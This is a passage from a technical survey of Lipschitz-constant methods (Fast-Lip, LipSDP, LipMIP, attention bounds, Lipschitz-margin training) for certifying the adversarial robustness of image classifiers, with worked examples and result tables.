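In deeper networks, the method has to work backwards from the output, one layer at a time. At each unit, it needs a range for the product JΔ, where J is the slope of the network's output with respect to the unit's output, and Δ is the unit's own slope, 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. If Δ is uncertain and J can have either sign, the product depends on two unknowns.

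RecurJac, an improved version of Fast-Lip, handles this case with a fixed interval. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the interval for JΔ is also −1.5 to 1.5, whatever the value of J. Shi and colleagues replace the interval with two straight lines that depend on J. In this example, JΔ is at least (J − 1.5)/2 and at most (J + 1.5)/2. They prove that no other pair of straight lines gives tighter bounds.

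The lines help because the same J can enter the calculation more than once. Suppose that a second unit, which is always on, contributes −J/2 to the same slope. The total is JΔ − J/2, which lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The lines give exactly this range because the J terms cancel, while the fixed interval gives bounds of −2.25 and 2.25.

Shi and colleagues build the whole calculation on linear bound propagation, a technique from neural network verifiers that passes linear bounds from layer to layer and runs efficiently on graphics cards. If time allows, they add branch and bound, which picks a unit whose state is uncertain, computes a bound with the unit on and another with it off, and keeps splitting the case with the largest bound. The largest bound over the remaining cases is valid for the whole ball.

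They tested the method on the ∞-norm constants of image classifiers, averaged over 100 test images. The table gives their results without branching.

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
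| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

Sixty seconds of branching reduced the bound for the fully connected network from 688 to 397, but reduced the bound for the convolutional MNIST network only from 5,473 to 5,459.

A bound can be much smaller than the layer product and still be too large to give a useful certificate. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the bound is about 350 times smaller than the product, but it is still 1.05 million. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the whole-network form of the certificate would then require a logit gap of about 8,200 to certify a single 8-bit step of 1/255. For the fully connected MNIST network, the bound is 397, and the required gap would be 3.1.

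### Semidefinite programs

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues proposed in 2019, bounds the 2-norm constant by considering all the layers at once. Luo and colleagues set out its formulation. Take any two inputs to a network with one hidden layer, and let Δx be the difference between them. Let Δu_i be the resulting difference in the input to hidden unit i, and Δz_i the difference in its output. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so Δz_i lies between 0 and Δu_i, and therefore

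Δz_i (Δu_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for the smallest number t, together with one non-negative multiplier τ_i for each unit, for which

‖W₁Δz‖² − t‖Δx‖² + 2 Σᵢ τ_i Δz_i (Δu_i − Δz_i) ≤ 0

holds for every Δx and Δz, where W₁ is the matrix of output weights. For a real pair of inputs, the sum is never negative, so dropping it leaves ‖W₁Δz‖² ≤ t‖Δx‖². The left side is the squared change in the output, so √t is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

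The condition holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising t under this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find.

For the small network, the best multipliers are 0.48, 0.48 and 4.8. They give t = 5.76, so the bound is 2.4 and the certified radius is 0.417. This bound is tighter than the layer product because the program accounts for the alignment between the layers. But the program has a separate constraint for each unit, and these constraints don't rule out the first two units being on together.

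The matrix has a row for every input feature and every hidden unit, so the amount of computation grows quickly with network size. In tests by Shi and colleagues on fully connected networks with 16 inputs, LipSDP took 11 seconds with 32 units per hidden layer and 103 seconds with 64. With 128, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds. It could not handle any of their image classifiers. For ∞-norm perturbations, one has to multiply its result by √d, where d is the number of input features. This factor is 28 for an MNIST image.

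Shrinking the network first can reduce the computation. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) find their semidefinite programs intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs. They therefore construct a reduced network with identical outputs in a neighbourhood of the chosen input, and bound its Lipschitz constant instead. Dropping the third unit from the small network is a reduction of this kind, and LipSDP then gives 0.4 for the ball with R = 0.5.

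Ebihara and colleagues also add constraints that describe a ReLU more accurately than the constraint that its slope lies between 0 and 1 does. The dual of their program gives a test that can confirm that a computed upper bound is exact, which is useful because the bound alone does not show how loose it is.

### Exact constants by integer programming

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) introduced LipMIP, which computes the exact local constant for perturbations in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. LipMIP turns the gradient calculation into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

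Each ReLU gets a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Linear constraints tie a to the sign of the unit's input. The gradient calculation then multiplies slopes by these variables, and a product y = v·a is not linear. But if v is known to lie between l and u, four linear inequalities express the same thing:

l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and v − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ v − l(1 − a).

The constraints force y = v when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. LipMIP gets the limits l and u from the same bound propagation as Fast-Lip, then uses a standard solver to find the largest dual norm the gradient can reach in the ball.

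For the small network with R = 2, the slope is −0.2a₁ − 0.2a₂ − 2a₃, where a₁ can be 1 only if x ≥ 0, a₂ only if x ≤ 0, and a₃ only if x ≥ 0.5. The slope is steepest when a₁ = a₃ = 1 and a₂ = 0, which gives the exact Lipschitz constant of 2.2.

With R below 0.5, the same program returns 0.4 instead of 0.2, because the first two units share a kink at x = 0 and the constraints allow a₁ = a₂ = 1 there. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such cases by assuming that the network is in general position. For a network with one input, this means that no two units switch at the same point. They prove that almost every choice of weights and biases satisfies this assumption. The small network is an exception, but changing the second unit's bias from 0 to 0.001 would put it in general position. Both units would then be on between x = 0 and x = 0.001, and the local constant really would be 0.4.

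The solver may take exponential time. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ∞-norm or 1-norm constant of every ReLU network to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. The hypothesis is a standard assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. The proof relates the problem to finding the largest set of unconnected points in a graph, which is one of the hardest problems to approximate. This is a worst-case result, so good bounds on particular networks are still possible.

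Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be loose. The next table shows results by Shi and colleagues for the fully connected networks with 16 inputs. The last row is LipMIP with a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Method | 32 units per layer | 64 units per layer | 128 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 24.3 | 33.0 | 49.4 |
| RecurJac | 12.4 | 20.3 | 47.2 |
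| Shi and colleagues, no branching | 12.3 | 17.5 | 35.7 |
| LipMIP | 12.1 (exact) | 102.6 (stopped) | 456.9 (stopped) |

LipMIP found the exact constant in 16 seconds for the narrowest network, and Shi and colleagues' bound was within 2% of it. For a network twice as wide, 1,000 seconds of integer programming gave a bound three times as large as the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which takes a fraction of a second to compute.

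LipBaB, another exact method, combines interval bounds with branch and bound. It found the same constant for the narrowest network in 3 seconds, but its results for the wider networks were also loose when time ran out. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses an integer program with quadratic constraints to bound the constant from below and above, and gives conditions under which these bounds are exact.

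Computing an exact Lipschitz constant is an inefficient way to certify a single image. Jordan and Dimakis note that exact verifiers based on integer programming encode only the network's forward pass, while LipMIP encodes both the forward and backward passes. A verifier therefore solves a smaller problem, and it determines exactly whether the label can change within a given radius, whereas the exact constant gives only a lower bound on the robustness radius. Exact constants are mainly useful as a reference for measuring the errors of other methods.

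### Exact constants compared with sampled and bounded ones

Jordan and Dimakis ran eight methods on two kinds of network. The first kind had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and was trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They measured its Lipschitz constant in ∞-norm balls of radius 0.1. The second kind had ten inputs and 70 hidden units, and was trained on artificial data. They measured its Lipschitz constant over a whole cube with sides of length 1. The table shows how far each method's result was from the exact constant on average.

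| Method | Kind of result | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 21 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractional variables | Upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
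| SeqLip | Estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | +99% |
| Layer product | Upper bound | Under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

Dividing a logit gap by CLEVER's constant instead of the exact one would give a quotient 1.59 times as large on the digits and 0.78 times as large on the artificial data. CLEVER's error therefore changes direction between the two kinds of network, and you cannot tell the direction from the score alone. The fitted distribution contributed little on the digits, where it moved the estimate from 58% to 63% of the true constant.

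All the claimed upper bounds were above the exact constant, but their order depended on the data. Fast-Lip was tighter than LipSDP on the digits and much looser on the artificial data, probably because of the size of the region. In a ball of radius 0.1, many units cannot change state, and Fast-Lip uses this. Over a whole cube, few units have a fixed state, and Fast-Lip allows the rest to take their worst states independently. LipSDP works with the 2-norm, so part of its error on the digits probably comes from converting its result to another norm.

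The LipMIP variant in the fourth row lets each on/off variable take any value between 0 and 1, which removes the hard part of the problem. On the digits, it was 300 times faster than the exact method and gave the tightest upper bound.

Jordan and Dimakis also used exact constants to study how training changes a network. On artificial data, the constant rose during training under every method they tried, and the errors of the other estimators grew with it. Penalising large weights produced a larger constant than no penalty, although such a penalty is a natural way to try to reduce the layer product. Adversarial training with a single-step attack kept the constant lowest. A loose bound could not have shown these results reliably, but they come from small networks and may not carry over to large ones.

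### Attention

Standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues attribute this to its weights, which depend on the input. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. The weights are the softmax of inner products between tokens.

Two tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Call them x₁ and x₂, and let all the weight matrices be 1. The first output is

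x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) / (1 + e^(−x₁(x₂ − x₁))).

At x₁ = 0 the two tokens have equal weight, so the output is x₂/2. Increasing x₁ slightly shifts weight towards x₂, which changes the output more when the tokens are further apart. The slope with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + x₂²/4, which is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and about 2,500 for x₂ = 100. This slope has no upper limit, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

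A bound is possible when the inputs are restricted to a ball, and Luo and colleagues collect three recent bounds of this kind for the 2-norm. In each, W_V is the matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging, n is the number of tokens, and A is the product of the two matrices that compute the attention weights, scaled by the usual square-root factor.

- Hu and colleagues (2024) bound the constant in a ball around any input. Their bound grows with the square of the input's norm and roughly with the square of n.
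- Castin and colleagues (2024) cover a ball of radius δ around zero with √3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖²δ⁴(4n + 1) + n). For long sequences this grows only with the square root of n.
- Yudin and colleagues (2025) use ‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖x‖²‖A‖ m), where P is the matrix of attention weights at x and m is the largest spectral norm of the softmax's Jacobian over the rows of P.

For the two-token example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, the true steepest slope at the input is about 25.5. Hu and colleagues' formula gives 1,200 for a very small ball, Castin and colleagues' gives 520 for the ball of radius 10 around zero, and Yudin and colleagues' gives 101. Yudin and colleagues' bound is tighter because it uses the attention weights at the input. If almost all the weight in each row is on one token, m is close to zero and the bound is close to ‖W_V‖‖P‖.

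Because P and m depend on x, the formula's value at one point bounds the slope only at that point. A certificate requires the largest value the formula takes anywhere in the ball.

Bounding a whole transformer's Lipschitz constant also requires a limit on the size of the tokens that reach each layer. For images, pixel values between 0 and 1 limit the tokens at the start. Attention alone does not make them grow much, because a weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. But most transformers add each layer's output to its input, so if ‖W_V‖ is 1, the longest token can double in length at every attention layer. By the twelfth layer, the squared norm in these formulas could be about four million times as large as at the first, even without counting the other layers in between. The full network's bound is the product of its layers' bounds, so it is finite but far too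 large to certify a useful radius unless the network's design keeps the tokens and weights small.

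## Why guaranteed radii fall short of the true distance

A certified radius based on a Lipschitz constant is usually smaller than the robustness radius, often many times smaller. Tsuzuku and colleagues break the shortfall into three parts with a chain of inequalities:

gap / L ≤ gap / L_global ≤ gap / L_local ≤ robustness radius.

Here L is the upper bound that an algorithm computes from the weights, L_global is the exact Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and L_local is the exact constant near the input. A better algorithm can close the gap between L and L_global, and a local analysis can replace L_global with L_local. The last inequality remains even when every constant is exact.

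### The chain in the small network

The table follows the chain for the small network at x = 0, where the gap is 1.

| Slope in the denominator | Size | Radius | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3.50 | 0.286 | |
| Exact global constant | 2.2 | 0.4545 | 1.59 |
| Exact local constant | 0.2 within 0.5 of the input | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Average slope on the way to the label change | 1.1 | 0.909 | 1.82 |

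The product of the gains is 3.18, the ratio of the true radius to the radius guaranteed by the layer norms. An exact local Lipschitz constant closes less than half of the gap between the true radius and the radius guaranteed by an exact global constant.

The final gain of 1.82 comes entirely from the step where Hein and Andriushchenko's proof replaces the average slope along the walk with the maximum over the ball. The rest of the proof is exact for a single input variable, because the slope and the walk then lie along the same line.

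Using two balls recovers most of this loss. Suppose the slope is at most L₁ within distance R₁ of the input and at most L₂ within a larger distance R₂. The margin can fall by at most L₁R₁ in the first ball and by at most L₂ per unit after that, so the label is safe up to a distance of

R₁ + (gap − L₁R₁) / L₂,

provided that this is no more than R₂. With exact constants, the small network gets 0.5 + 0.9/2.2 = 0.909, the true radius. With the bounds of 0.4 and 2.4 that Fast-Lip computes for the two balls, it gets 0.833.

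Networks with several inputs can have a further loss that local Lipschitz constants don't recover. Take the margin function 1 − x₁ + 2|x₂| at the origin. Its gradient has 2-norm √5 wherever it exists, so every local and global constant is √5 and the certified radius is 0.447. The true radius is 1, because moving in x₂ only raises the margin. The Lipschitz constant includes the slope in x₂, even though an adversary starting from the origin cannot use that slope to lower the margin.

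Bounding the margin itself instead of its slope avoids both losses. Fast-Lin, introduced alongside Fast-Lip in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, does this with straight lines. If a ReLU's input y lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u, its output lies between the parallel lines uy/(u − l) and u(y − l)/(u − l). Replacing each such ReLU with one of these lines gives a linear lower bound on the margin, which is easy to minimise over the ball. For the small network and a ball of radius R above 0.5, the minimum of this bound is 2 − 2.3R, so Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 0.870. The true minimum of the margin is slightly higher, at 2 − 2.2R.

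### Measured losses in a digit classifier

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated each factor in the chain for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on MNIST without regularisation. The factors were 39.9 from the computed bound to the global constant, 1.13 from the global to the local constant, and 1.82 from the local constant to the distance found by the DeepFool attack. The last factor matches the small network's 1.82 by coincidence. Multiplied together, the three factors come to about 82.

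The median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one 8-bit step in nine pixels. DeepFool's median distortion was 0.97. If the estimated factors are right, an exact global constant would have raised the median guarantee to about 0.48 and an exact local constant to about 0.54. Multiplying the layer norms would then account for most of the gap, and the Lipschitz approach itself would account for a factor of about two.

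However, these factors are estimates too. To estimate a local constant, Tsuzuku and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the image 100 times and kept the largest gradient. They took the largest of these local values as the global constant. Both numbers are lower bounds on the true constants, so the corresponding radii are too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that the last inequality in the chain may therefore fail.

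Sampling errors change how the total divides between the factors, but not the total itself, which depends only on the computed bound and the attack. The change can be large, as in the small network with 783 ignored inputs. The noise had a variance of 1/784 per pixel, so x₁ = 0.5 is 14 standard deviations away and all the samples would have slope 0.2. The estimated factors would then be 17.5, 1 and 0.18 instead of 1.59, 1.10 and 1.82. Their product would still be 3.18, but the layer norms would seem to account for more than the whole loss.

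The error on a real network is probably less extreme. In Jordan and Dimakis's comparison on small digit classifiers, the largest sampled gradient was 42% below the exact constant on average. If the same error applied here, the gain from the computed bound to the exact local constant would be about 26 instead of 45, and the gain from there to the attack distortion would be 3.1 instead of 1.82. These corrections are rough because that comparison used a different norm and different networks. The looseness of the computed bound would still account for most of the shortfall.

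The factor of 1.13 between global and local constants is the least reliable of the three. All the samples came from points at a distance of about 1 from some test image, but the network may be steepest far from any image, so the true global constant could be much larger than the sampled one. In that case, using a global constant would account for more of the shortfall and the layer norms for less.

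DeepFool can also overstate the distance to the nearest label change, which would make both the last factor and the total too high. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the last factor was more than 2.4. All three factors move much closer to 1 when training targets the bound itself (see the next section).

### Global and local guarantees

Hein and Andriushchenko compared global and local guarantees on their networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the average ratio of the global certified radius to the local one on test images.

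| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local guaranteed radius was larger than the global one in every setting, by a factor of 1.4 to 7.7. But both radii are computed bounds. The global one uses the product of two layer norms, and the local one uses Hein and Andriushchenko's formula for pairs of hidden units. Their ratio therefore combines the loss from the layer norms with the loss from using a global constant, and does not show how large either loss is.

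On MNIST, the Cross-Lipschitz network has by far the lowest ratio, probably because the penalty flattens the margin functions near the training images, which the local formula reflects, but does not act directly on the layer norms. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to give useful guarantees for deep networks. The median radius of 0.012 for the unregularised digit classifier supports their conclusion, at least for networks with ordinary training.

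### Methods side by side

We can measure how much of the true distance each method certifies with an exact solver, but only on tiny networks. The 2018 paper on fast certification compared several methods with Reluplex, an exact verifier, on MNIST networks with 20 units per hidden layer. It averaged the ∞-norm radii over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen target class.

| Method | Kind of result | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
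|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | Certified | 0.0270 | 0.0142 |
| Fast-Lin | Certified | 0.0309 | 0.0229 |
| Linear programs at every layer | Certified | 0.0319 | 0.0246 |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 0.0428 | 0.0385 |
| Reluplex | Exact | 0.0777 | 0.0682 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | Attack distortion | 0.0806 | 0.0811 |

Fast-Lip certifies about a third of the true distance with one hidden layer and about a fifth with two. The paper attributes this to depth, because units in the last layers are likely to be in an uncertain state, which makes Fast-Lip too pessimistic. Fast-Lin is closer, but it still certifies only 40% with one hidden layer and 34% with two. Even the much slower linear programs certify only a little more.

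CLEVER's average score is about 55% of the exact distance for both networks. This is closer than any certificate and errs on the safe side, though individual scores may still exceed the exact distance. The attack overestimates the distance by 4% for the network with one hidden layer and by 19% for the network with two.

Reluplex took an average of 38 seconds per image on the smaller network and 11.6 hours on the larger one. Fast-Lip took about five milliseconds on both.

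The same paper tested the layer product only on larger networks, for which exact distances were infeasible to compute. The next table gives results for networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, again for MNIST and random targets, with the attack distortion in place of the exact distance.

| Method | ∞-norm, one hidden layer | ∞-norm, two | 2-norm, one | 2-norm, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 0.00263 | 0.00007 | 0.402 | 0.102 |
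| Fast-Lip | 0.0251 | 0.0124 | 0.590 | 0.270 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.0308 | 0.0222 | 0.633 | 0.439 |
| CLEVER | 0.0708 | 0.0717 | 1.284 | 1.244 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.1291 | 0.1484 | 1.878 | 2.039 |

In the 2-norm with one hidden layer, the layer product does reasonably well. The attack distortion is 4.7 times its guaranteed radius, compared with 3.2 times for Fast-Lip. With a second hidden layer, the layer product's factor rises to 20. In the ∞-norm, its factor is 49 with one hidden layer and about 2,000 with two. The ∞-norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit, so it leaves out all cancellation between positive and negative weights, and each further layer multiplies the error.

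No method is best in every case. For networks with one hidden layer, Fast-Lip certified an average radius of 5.10 against 1-norm perturbations, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin, but Fast-Lin did better in the other two norms.

Even a perfect certificate is small when the true radius is small. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer network. The margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 at the same image, more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56's prediction changes.

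### Sharp transitions and separated classes

A Lipschitz constant small enough for good guarantees may also prevent a classifier from being accurate. Hein and Andriushchenko's argument against global constants suggests such a conflict, because their ideal classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes.

A sharp transition in the score weakens the guarantee, even when a smoother score would assign the same labels. Suppose one class is at x = −1, the other is at x = 1, and the score rises from −1 to 1 between x = −0.05 and x = 0.05. Its slope on that interval is 20, so the global certificate at x = 1 is 1/20 = 0.05, although the label changes only at a distance of 1. The score f(x) = x assigns the same labels but has slope 1 everywhere, so its certificate at x = 1 equals the full distance.

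The distance between classes limits how large the logit gaps can be relative to the slope, and this ratio limits the guaranteed radius. A large Lipschitz constant does not by itself make the radius small, since rescaling the logits changes the constant without changing any label.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that well-separated classes leave enough room. If inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some function f has a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r around every input in the data, and the sign of f is the correct label throughout the ball of radius r. One such function is

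f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r.

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the slope of f is at most 1/r. At every data point, |f| is at least 1. Dividing |f| by this slope bound therefore guarantees a radius of at least r. No classifier can guarantee more than r for both members of a pair that have different labels and are exactly 2r apart.

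Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove a similar result for a finite dataset and measure how far apart the classes are in real images. In the 2-norm, 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, and 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away. Guarantees of half those distances, about 2.0 and 2.3, are possible for those images. In the ∞-norm, half the separation is 0.49 for MNIST and 0.196 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is close to the limit of 0.5, since a perturbation of that size can turn any image uniform grey.

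These are existence proofs, and they don't show that training can find such a classifier. Huster and colleagues build their classifier from cones centred on the training examples. Its score is zero at any input not close to one of these examples, and they expect it to generalise poorly. The 2020 theorem covers every input the data distribution can produce, but constructing f would require knowing the whole distribution in advance.

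### What ReLU layers with bounded norms cannot represent

Huster and colleagues also object that, even when a suitable function exists, a ReLU network may be unable to represent it with a small layer product.

The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). In the ∞-norm, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so the product of the layer norms is 2, twice the true constant. It has been proved that no ReLU network computing |x| has a smaller product.

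The proof uses a quantity called intrinsic variability. For a function of one variable, this is the total amount by which the slope changes along the line, plus the size of the slope at the far left and at the far right. A straight line with slope s has intrinsic variability 2|s|. Applying a ReLU never increases intrinsic variability, and the intrinsic variability of a weighted sum of functions is at most the weighted sum of their intrinsic variabilities. A network with layer product k therefore has intrinsic variability of at most 2k along any line through the input space. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so its intrinsic variability is 4, and a network that computes it must have k of at least 2.

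Oscillating functions are worse. The slope of sin x changes by a total of 4 in every period, so k has to grow by about 2 per period, and no finite k is enough for the whole real line.

This limit can halve the guaranteed radius. If the inputs −1 and 1 belong to one class and 0 belongs to another, the score 0.5 − |x| labels all three correctly and guarantees a radius of 0.5 at each. If a ReLU network with layer product 1 instead has a certified radius of a at all three inputs, its score must rise by at least 2a from −1 to 0 and fall by at least 2a from 0 to 1, which requires an intrinsic variability of at least 8a. The limit is 2, so a is at most 0.25.

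The theorem allows the small network's layer product to equal the exact constant, 2.2. The network's slope goes from −0.2 to −2.2 without changing sign, so its intrinsic variability is 2 + 0.2 + 2.2 = 4.4, which is compatible with that product. The layer product exceeds the exact constant when the slope changes sign, as it must wherever a class lies between two regions of another.

Huster and colleagues extend the limit to the 2-norm, arguing that a matrix's 2-norm is never larger than its ∞-norm. That is false for a column of two ones, whose 2-norm is √2 and whose ∞-norm is 1. But a similar difficulty exists in the 2-norm. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues showed in 2019 that ReLU layers with bounded norms cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the size of the gradient.

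The limit applies to the layer product, not to the true Lipschitz constant, which is still 1 for the network that computes |x|, so a tighter bound can avoid it. Raghunathan and colleagues bound two layers together by considering every on/off pattern of the hidden units, and their bound for |x| is exactly 1. Huster and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a penalty on this joint bound. Its intrinsic variability along one line exceeded what any network with the same layer product could have, which suggests that the freedom to vary more was useful in practice. But the joint bound, like SeqLip, is still 2.4 for the small network.

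Another solution is to change the layers. GroupSort, an activation function by Anil and colleagues, sorts its inputs in small groups. Sorting x and −x in descending order puts |x| first, and every layer in this calculation has ∞-norm 1. A residual layer can also compute the absolute value, with a minus sign. The layer x − 2 max(0, x) equals −|x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, although the general rule for sums gives a bound of 3.

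Brau and colleagues' 2026 tutorial summarizes the current theory. GroupSort networks with bounded norms can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired, but the proof uses the ∞-norm and does not carry over easily to the 2-norm. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. Both results cover only networks with a single output, which is enough for a two-class margin function. The question is still open for networks with several outputs.

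### Signed-distance classifiers

The guaranteed radius equals the true distance when a two-class score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues call such models signed-distance classifiers. The score's gradient has 2-norm 1 wherever it exists, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the guaranteed radius is the absolute value of the score.

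No other 1-Lipschitz score exceeds this distance in absolute value. Wherever its gradient norm is below 1 between the input and the boundary, the score grows more slowly than the distance, so the certified radius is smaller than the true distance.

For the small network, the signed distance is 0.909 − x. Using it as the score gives the same label as the original network at every input, but raises the certified radius at x = 0 from 0.5 or less to 0.909, the true distance. The network's labels therefore cause none of the shortfall.

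Signed distances often contain folds that plain ReLU layers represent badly. With the three inputs at −1, 0 and 1, for example, the signed distance is 0.5 − |x|, which has a fold at x = 0. The gradient of a signed-distance classifier must also have norm exactly 1, which is a stricter condition than a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues state that a smooth score whose gradient has norm 1 in a region around the boundary equals the signed distance near the boundary. That condition alone doesn't guarantee equality further away.

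## Training for a large guaranteed radius

The small network's label stays the same within a radius of 0.909 around x = 0, but the radius certified from its weights is at most 0.5. Training can remove much of this kind of difference if the loss function includes the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because each update then enlarges the logit gaps relative to the bound. The Cross-Lipschitz penalty measures slopes only at the training inputs, so it trains on an estimate of the constant instead of the upper bound.

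### Lipschitz-margin training

In the method that Tsuzuku and colleagues call Lipschitz-margin training, the user chooses a radius c that every training input should reach. By the whole-network form of the certificate, an input with true class t has a certified radius of at least c if

f_t(x) ≥ f_i(x) + √2 c L for every other class i,

where L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of logits. Each training step turns this condition into a loss:

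1. Run the network on a batch of inputs to get their logits.
2. Compute L from the current weights.
3. Add √2 c L to every logit except that of the true class.
4. Apply the softmax and the cross-entropy loss to the altered logits.
5. Differentiate the loss and update the weights. L depends on the weights, so the update also takes into account how each weight affects L.

For example, the linear classifier for cat, dog and fox has logits 7, 5 and 6 at x = (1, 1), and L, the spectral norm of its weight matrix, is about 6.68. With c = 0.1, the amount added is 1.414 × 0.1 × 6.68, or about 0.94.

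| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Fox | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0.41 |
| c = 0.1 | 7 | 5.94 | 6.94 | 0.83 |
| c = 0.2 | 7 | 6.89 | 7.89 | 1.47 |

With c = 0.1, cat still has the highest logit, so the certified radius is at least 0.1 (it is 0.106). With c = 0.2, fox has a higher logit than cat, so the loss is high even though the true radius is 0.4. Training can lower the loss by widening the gaps between cat's logit and the others or by reducing L.

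Multiplying all the logits by 10 also multiplies the gaps and L by 10, so the altered gap keeps its sign and becomes ten times larger in size. This raises the loss for an input that fails the condition and lowers it for one that meets the condition. The same scaling raises the ordinary cross-entropy loss for incorrect predictions and lowers it for correct ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore describe their method as maximising the number of training inputs with a certified radius above c, to the extent that ordinary training maximises the number of correct predictions.

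They found that the full addition can make training unstable, so they add nothing for a misclassified input. For a correctly classified input, they limit the addition so that the runner-up at most ties with the true class. In the last row of the table, this limit would reduce the addition from 1.89 to 1 and the loss from 1.47 to 0.86. They also start with a small c and raise it to its target over the first five passes through the training data.

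### Why a very large c produces a constant function

Suppose the training set has two equally common classes, and take one input from each, a distance D apart. The logit gap can change by at most √2 L D from one input to the other. The method subtracts √2 c L from each input's gap, so the two altered gaps add up to at most √2 L (D − 2c). If c is larger than D/2, this total is negative unless L = 0.

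The loss on an altered gap u is ln(1 + e^(−u)). This function is convex, so the average loss of the two inputs is at least the loss at their average gap, and that loss is ln 2 or more. A constant classifier with two equal logits has L = 0 and a loss of ln 2. So when c is more than half the distance between any two training inputs with different labels, no classifier has a lower loss than the constant one. Two MNIST images are never more than 28 apart, so c = 14 is certainly large enough.

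At smaller values of c, only the pairs closer than 2c conflict, and the network cannot achieve the required radius on both inputs of such a pair. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe the trained network as an interpolation between a constant function and an expressive function that is far from smooth.

### Results on digits and house numbers

With Lipschitz-margin training, the three looseness factors for the MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers fell from 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82 to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The median ratio of attack distortion to certified radius was 1.72. Unlike the individual factors, this overall ratio does not rely on sampled Lipschitz constants.

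The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median distance of 0.97 at which DeepFool changed the ordinary network's label. Changing one greyscale pixel moves an image by at most 1, so for more than half of the test images no single-pixel change can alter the label. These guarantees hold only if the computed spectral norms are accurate, an assumption the next section examines.

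The guarantee is much weaker in the ∞-norm. A 2-norm radius of 1.02 covers an ∞-norm radius of only 1.02/28, or 0.036. With the same architecture, Kolter and Wong had certified an ∞-norm radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images, although their method requires far more computation.

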